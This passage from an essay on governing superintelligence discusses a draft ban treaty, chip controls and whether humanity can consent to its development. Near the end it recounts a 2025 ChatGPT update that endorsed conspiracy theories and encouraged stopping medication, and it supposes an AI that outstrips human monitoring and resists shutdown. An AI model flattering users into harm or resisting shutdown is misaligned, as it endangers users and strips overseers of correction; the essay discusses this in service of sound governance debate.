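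Secret development is a further problem. Krueger (2026), in *The midterms weren’t really about data centers*, proposes to stop making chips that can train AI and instead make chips that can only run approved models. Smuggled chips could then not be used to advance the technology. He and his co-authors think governments could find and control more than 99.9 per cent of existing chips.

That may still leave too many chips unaccounted for. If the world had 20 million chips as powerful as an H100, the missing 0.1 per cent would be 20,000. Working together, they could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 14 hours and 10²⁶ in about two months. A country would have to gather many of those chips in one place and hide their power use, which would be difficult, but the calculation shows why the draft treaty also relies on whistleblowers and spies.

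### Enforcement and the abuse of power

A government that can inspect data centres, forbid research and question scientists could use these powers against its opponents. Scher and colleagues admit this but argue that continuing the AI race is worse, because one to ten people might end up controlling superintelligence. Their argument depends on somebody being able to control it, while the main argument for the ban is that nobody knows how. Control by a few people and loss of control are both possible, but the more likely one is, the less weight the other should get.

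The draft's monitoring is still far narrower than Bostrom's "freedom tags", because it covers chips and specialists instead of everyone's daily life. Whether it can stay that narrow depends on when governments act. In August 2025, it was unclear whether existing models could contribute much to building superintelligence, so Scher and colleagues concentrated on stopping new training. By November 2026, METR attributed most of the acceleration at Anthropic to the use of AI in research. A ban that began now would probably also have to control how people use existing models, and so monitor the work of many more companies and individuals.

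### Vague definitions and long sentences

The American bill defines a precursor trait as any that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on its list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Reason points out that the sponsors said in September that current models can automate research and hack into computers. By their own description, the bill would outlaw systems that companies already use. It would also ban possessing or funding such a system, and punish reckless violations as well as deliberate ones.

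Reason further objects that the bill would ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. That objection is weaker, because speed limits also punish drivers who have hurt nobody. A more serious problem is that an engineer, unlike a driver who can check their speed, may not know what a model can do until after training it. A person who risks 20 years in prison should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids.

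The draft treaty avoids much of this vagueness by counting operations, which developers can estimate before training begins. But the count measures danger only roughly. If training methods kept becoming three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations now would take 10²⁴ in about two years, and the bill's pause would no longer cover it. A lower limit would also cover more models that are harmless.

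Legislators could combine the two approaches by basing criminal penalties on a numerical limit and letting a regulator test models for dangerous traits. The regulator could order a company to stop, and the company would commit a crime only if it disobeyed. The draft treaty has a similar arrangement for research, in which a division answers researchers' questions about what is allowed. The combined approach would be slower than banning everything suspicious at once, but it would not criminalize people for misjudging their own model.

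### A ban that never ends

Bostrom warns that a temporary ban could become permanent. Experts may never agree that superintelligence is safe, and politicians may keep the ban because they would risk blame for a disaster but not for cures that never arrived. Under the draft treaty, either the United States or China could veto ending the ban, even if every other country wanted to end it. All members would attend a review conference every three years, but only the Executive Council could change the treaty.

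Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment will be, so governments should prepare for a long ban in case researchers need it, even if leaders later decide that a shorter one is acceptable. There is good reason for caution, since governments can lift a mistaken ban but nobody can undo a launch that kills everyone. However, a mistaken ban can also do permanent harm, because lifting it would not bring back the people who died while it was in force.

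An end date protects people from an outdated vaccine mandate, but it would be riskier for an AI ban. Austria's mandate could have lapsed without exposing everyone to a new danger, whereas if a deadlocked legislature let an AI ban lapse, companies might resume training before anyone had made it safer. It would be safer to continue the ban by default and require an independent body to report each year on whether published conditions for lifting it had been met. If they had, the governments would have to lift the ban or explain to their own voters why they were keeping it.

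The draft treaty would let the Executive Council limit how many AI chips factories make each year. A limit would reduce the risk of the sudden advance that Bostrom fears at the end of a pause, but it would also leave fewer chips to run the systems people already rely on.

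## Ways of asking humanity for its consent

Both sides of the AI dispute appeal to consent. Häggström wants a majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence, and the Statement on Superintelligence would keep a ban in place until there was "strong public buy-in". Neither proposal requires unanimity, since, as Hansson argued, individual vetoes would block every large project. But no institution has ever put a question to all eight billion people. Consent would be much easier to establish if people had already given it without noticing, or if it were enough that they would consent.

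### Tacit consent

John Locke faced a similar difficulty in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He held that governments get their authority from the consent of the governed, but hardly anyone had ever explicitly given it. He answered that anyone who uses a country's territory, even just by travelling on its roads, tacitly consents to obey its laws while there.

David Hume replied in his essay "Of the Original Contract" (1748) that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives day to day on his wages has no real choice about leaving his country. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship while asleep and can leave only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Hume thought it absurd to say that this man accepts the captain's authority by staying.

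By Locke's reasoning, people who use AI products might count as consenting to the companies' plans. According to Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users in June 2026, and Google's Gemini and Meta AI each have roughly as many. But even if nobody used more than one of the three, about five billion people would use none of them.

Using a chatbot implies little consent to the risks of developing superintelligence. The philosopher A. John Simmons gave the example of a chairman who proposes a meeting on Tuesday and asks whether anyone objects. Silence counts as consent there because everyone knows what he is asking and could easily speak up. But nobody asks a person who wants a chatbot to correct an email whether she accepts the danger from superintelligence, and she would still face it if she closed her account. Her subscription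 helps pay for the research, so she may share some responsibility for it, but subscribing doesn't give the company permission to endanger her, let alone her neighbours.

### Hypothetical consent

John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that fair principles are those people would choose if they did not know their own wealth, talents or place in society. Ronald Dworkin objected two years later that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, but learns on Tuesday that it is worth far more. A buyer cannot make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday just because he would have agreed on Monday.

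Dworkin accepted that such thought experiments can bring out reasons for thinking an arrangement fair, but those reasons then have to justify it on their own, because nobody actually agreed to it.

Doctors sometimes rely on hypothetical consent. They operate on an unconscious accident victim because almost anyone would want them to, and because waiting for her to wake could kill her. If she were awake, they would have to ask. Most of the people whom superintelligence would put at risk can be asked, so the same reasoning doesn't justify presuming their consent.

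What people would agree to also depends on what they know and care about, so whoever sets those conditions largely determines the answer. People who did not know how old or ill they were would accept a very high risk of extinction if they wanted only to maximise their life expectancy and believed Bostrom's figures. If they shared Aaronson's limit, they would refuse any risk above 2 per cent. They would also need an estimate of the risk. *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock* (Tang, 2026) reports that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, while other experts consider it negligible.

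### Polls on banning superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, the campaign group that organised the Statement, surveyed 2,000 American adults in late September and early October 2025. Sixty-four per cent thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5 per cent supported the status quo. The 64 per cent includes both people who would accept superintelligence once it was safe and people who never would.

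Polls in 2026 also found majorities for caution. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, thirteen days before Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in Congress. Voters were therefore judging a description of the bill, and their support does not show that they would accept 20-year prison sentences or a definition broad enough to cover existing AI systems.

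*AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* poll in which 63 per cent of Americans favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. Fewer (57 per cent) wanted immediate federal regulation, though a pause would normally be more drastic. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 per cent supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". Most Americans evidently want more caution, but these answers do not show how much they would give up for it. A slowdown could last a month or a decade, and someone who cares only about electricity bills might support a pause because it covers data centres.

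There is less evidence from other countries. In January 2025 YouGov polled about 2,300 British adults for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, and 60 per cent favoured outlawing AI smarter than humans. In a 2024 Ipsos survey about AI in general, 83 per cent of Chinese respondents but only 39 per cent of Americans thought that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos did not ask about superintelligence, and its Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole. Still, the gap is a good reason not to assume that the rest of the world agrees with Americans.

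If 64 per cent of people everywhere supported a ban, about 2.9 billion of the world's eight billion people would still not have agreed to it. Pollsters usually question only adults, who number about 5.6 billion. If 64 per cent of adults supported a ban, that would be 3.6 billion people, less than half of humanity. The companies are in a much weaker position by the same count. If 5 per cent of people everywhere wanted development to continue as it is, 7.6 billion would not have agreed to that.

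Frazier (2026) notes in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* that polls give only broad indications of what the public thinks of different proposals. Polls are also a poor way to obtain consent, because people who answer them are giving an opinion and do not expect it to bind anyone. Even if a poll found that most patients favoured an operation, a surgeon would still need each patient's consent.

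### Elections, referendums and treaties

Voters, unlike poll respondents, know that their answers have consequences. In the American midterm elections of November 2026, 40 of the 41 ballot measures on data centres went against the industry. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had campaigned for a moratorium on building data centres. Krueger, who wants a pause on AI, argues that voters were objecting to AI development itself. Given the polls, many probably were, but others may have objected only to a data centre near their homes and been happy for a company to build it somewhere else.

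An election also leaves the winners free to make decisions that nobody voted on. In late September 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies met President Trump and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement under which the companies would regulate themselves. Austin points out that the public did not vote on it. Trump had earlier threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory powers against companies that tried to slow down.

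A referendum avoids this problem by asking about one thing, as Maine did about vaccine exemptions. A worldwide referendum could also require a majority of both voters and countries, just as a change to the Swiss constitution needs a majority of both voters and cantons, so that a few populous countries could not outvote the rest. This would not protect minorities within a country, and the result would mean little where the government controls the newspapers and counts the votes. The V-Dem Institute, which measures democracy around the world, estimated in 2025 that 72 per cent of people lived in autocracies.

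Treaties depend on the consent of governments, so they have the same weakness, but they do already exist. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. However, manufacturers could develop substitutes for those chemicals, and no government expected to gain a decisive military advantage from making refrigerants.

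The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a more worrying precedent. India, Israel and Pakistan acquired nuclear weapons without ever joining it, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003. International law generally lets a state stay out of a treaty, which makes the consent of those that join more genuine. But if one project could endanger everyone, a treaty that any state can refuse will not protect the countries that signed. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty avoids this problem only by including threats against countries that refuse.

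### The proposal for a global citizens' assembly

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery to resemble the wider population. They hear from experts, discuss a question for days or weeks, and make recommendations. They learn far more about the subject than people who answer a poll or vote in a referendum. In their essay calling the AI race a stag hunt, Landemore and Tang propose a global assembly independent of AI companies and national governments.

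Landemore and Tang insist on independence because each competitor would have to trust reports that the others were slowing down. In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. But the companies would hire these evaluators and set the risk thresholds themselves, so a rival company, let alone a rival government, would have little reason to trust the results. Landemore and Tang therefore want both technical verification and a witness that every side finds credible.

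Choosing the members of a global citizens' assembly is hard but possible, as the Global Assembly on the climate and ecological crisis showed in 2021. A lottery weighted by population first picked 100 places around the world. Local organisations recruited several candidates near each place, and a second lottery chose one person for each place, balancing the group by characteristics such as age and sex. The members came from 49 countries. They met online for 68 hours over about eleven weeks, with interpreters, and the organisers helped members without an internet connection.

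The members of the Global Assembly wrote a declaration calling for, among other things, stronger enforcement of the Paris Agreement, and presented it at the UN climate conference in Glasgow. The governments there had no duty to respond, and the declaration had no visible effect on what they agreed. The assembly showed that 100 strangers, many of them poor, could deliberate across dozens of languages, but it gave governments no reason to do what they asked. Democracy Without Borders reported that organisers later planned a permanent global assembly, to start at a UN summit in 2024. A campaign called Citizens' Track on AI now aims to make such deliberation central to international AI governance.

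Taiwan's experience was more encouraging. In 2024, when Tang was digital minister, the government texted 200,000 random phone numbers asking how to handle fraudulent advertisements made with AI. Tang says it then chose 447 people who matched the wider population. They met online in groups of ten, and each group could put forward only ideas that all its members could live with. Tang calls this "Consent, if not consensus". According to Tang's website, *Cyber Ambassador Taiwan*, 85 per cent of the assembly agreed on measures such as making platforms liable for losses from unsolicited deepfakes, and a law followed with support from several parties.

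The government listened to this assembly, but it had convened the assembly to deal with a problem that almost everyone except the fraudsters wanted solved. Governments have much less reason to listen to an assembly that tells them to give up a lead over a rival.

### What would make governments listen?

In August 2026 Landemore set out a fuller plan. The AI companies would begin by using their chatbots to ask people around the world what they want from AI and what it should never do. The companies could produce a draft within months, which groups of people would then discuss online. If time allowed, local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, would feed into a global assembly convened by the UN. The global assembly could approve, change or replace the earlier text.

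The final document would not be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court can enforce but which campaigners and governments cite against those who violate it. Countries that refused to take part could be excluded from joint safety research and from favourable arrangements for buying chips. This would put pressure on European countries, which depend on others for chips and computing power, but much less on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's advanced AI chips. Human rights norms also took decades to gain their influence, and Landemore doubts there are even a few years to spare.

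The chatbot stage has a different problem, because the companies would help ask the public whether they may continue. They can reach many people; in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 users in 159 countries within a week. But Landemore reports that *The Economist* compared 25 leading models with surveys of people in 88 countries and found that the models' values were often more extreme than the average person's. A summary written by such models could misrepresent what people said. Weinberg (2026) argues that democratic institutions cannot yet govern deliberation that relies on AI. The sample would also leave out the roughly two billion people who are not online.

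Landemore accepts that a document produced this way would have limited legitimacy, but points out that most early democratic constitutions were written without women, and later generations corrected the exclusion instead of discarding them. This is a good defence of a first draft of principles, but a poor one of using that draft to authorise superintelligence, because a fatal mistake would leave no later generation to correct it.

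Even a perfectly chosen assembly would leave almost everyone out. Tang acknowledges this about a global assembly of 10,000 people and suggests adding other ways to take part. Small peoples would usually have no member. The Marshall Islands has about 40,000 inhabitants, so an assembly of 1,000 drawn purely by lot from the world's population would have only about a 1 in 200 chance of including one of them. A community as small as the one the US Navy removed from Bikini would need a right that the assembly could not vote away.

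The philosopher Cristina Lafont objects that an assembly requires everyone else to defer blindly to a few people they did not choose. Three weekends of evidence may change a member's mind, but they do not change the minds of neighbours who were not there. One remedy is to let the assembly shape the proposal and the public decide. In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended changing the constitution's near-total ban on abortion, and in 2018 two-thirds of voters agreed. In *Democracy without division*, a sceptical review of Landemore's book on citizen rule, Rentoul (2026) grants that assemblies helped Irish politicians overcome inertia, but describes the French climate convention as President Macron's unsuccessful attempt to get round opposition to fuel taxes.

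An assembly would also need a question it could answer. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are well suited to judging how much risk a society should bear for the sake of its values, which does not normally require them to diagnose a technical incident. An assembly could therefore set something like Aaronson's 2 per cent limit. Experts would still have to estimate whether a particular system exceeded it, and they currently disagree too much for the limit to settle any case.

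### Children and people not yet born

About 2.4 billion people are under 18, and very few of them can vote. Parents usually consent on behalf of young children, but in a vote on superintelligence they would also have their own interests. In Bostrom's model, the best launch date is usually later for people with more years left to live, so a vote restricted to adults would exclude those with the most to gain from waiting. Older children could be consulted directly. In 2022, Ireland convened an assembly of 35 children, aged 7 to 17, to advise on biodiversity loss.

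Nobody can consult people who do not exist yet, so others have to speak for them. Wales has a commissioner for future generations, who can advise public bodies but cannot veto their decisions. In Japan, the economist Tatsuyoshi Saijo has asked residents of several towns to discuss local plans as if they were living in 2060. In Yahaba, residents who did this gave more weight to long-term needs than those who spoke as themselves. These methods may well improve decisions, but the views still come from the present generation.

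Derek Parfit's non-identity problem makes the consent of future people even harder to make sense of. Who is born depends on which people meet and when they have children, and superintelligence, or a long ban on it, would change both. After a few generations, the two policies would have produced entirely different people, so there is no single group whose consent both policies need. If superintelligence killed everyone, there would be no future people who could have refused. A limit on how much extinction risk the living may accept, whatever the result of a vote, would better protect the interests of later generations.

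### When nobody can withdraw

In April 2025 OpenAI changed the model behind ChatGPT, and users complained that it endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medication. The company reversed the change about a week later (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026, *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*). Nobody had asked the users beforehand, but their objections still had an effect because the company could go back to the earlier version.

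Most political consent can also be withdrawn. Voters who regret electing a government can remove it at the next election. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, observes that legislatures can safely hand powers to bodies such as central banks because they can monitor these bodies, assess their performance and take the powers back. An AI that understood people far better than they understood it would undermine that monitoring, and if it could also resist being switched off, a vote to end its authority would have no effect. The original vote would then bind everyone who later changed their mind or had been too young to take part.

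People can consent to something irreversible, as patients do when they agree to amputations. But a patient who cannot change her mind later needs more protection beforehand, even when she is deciding only for herself. For example, American federal rules normally require a 30-day wait between a patient's consent to a publicly funded sterilisation and the operation.

Asking the public repeatedly would not give the same protection if a single yes were enough. Suppose the public votes every year on launching superintelligence, with a 10 per cent chance each year of a majority in favour, perhaps because of a wave of optimism or a well-funded campaign. If the years are independent, the chance of at least one yes within ten years is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The public could refuse nine times and still get a launch, because only a yes is permanent. Requiring a majority in two consecutive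 years would reduce the chance to about 8 per cent. Real votes are not independent, so the protection would be weaker, but the rule would still prevent one unusual year from deciding the matter permanently.
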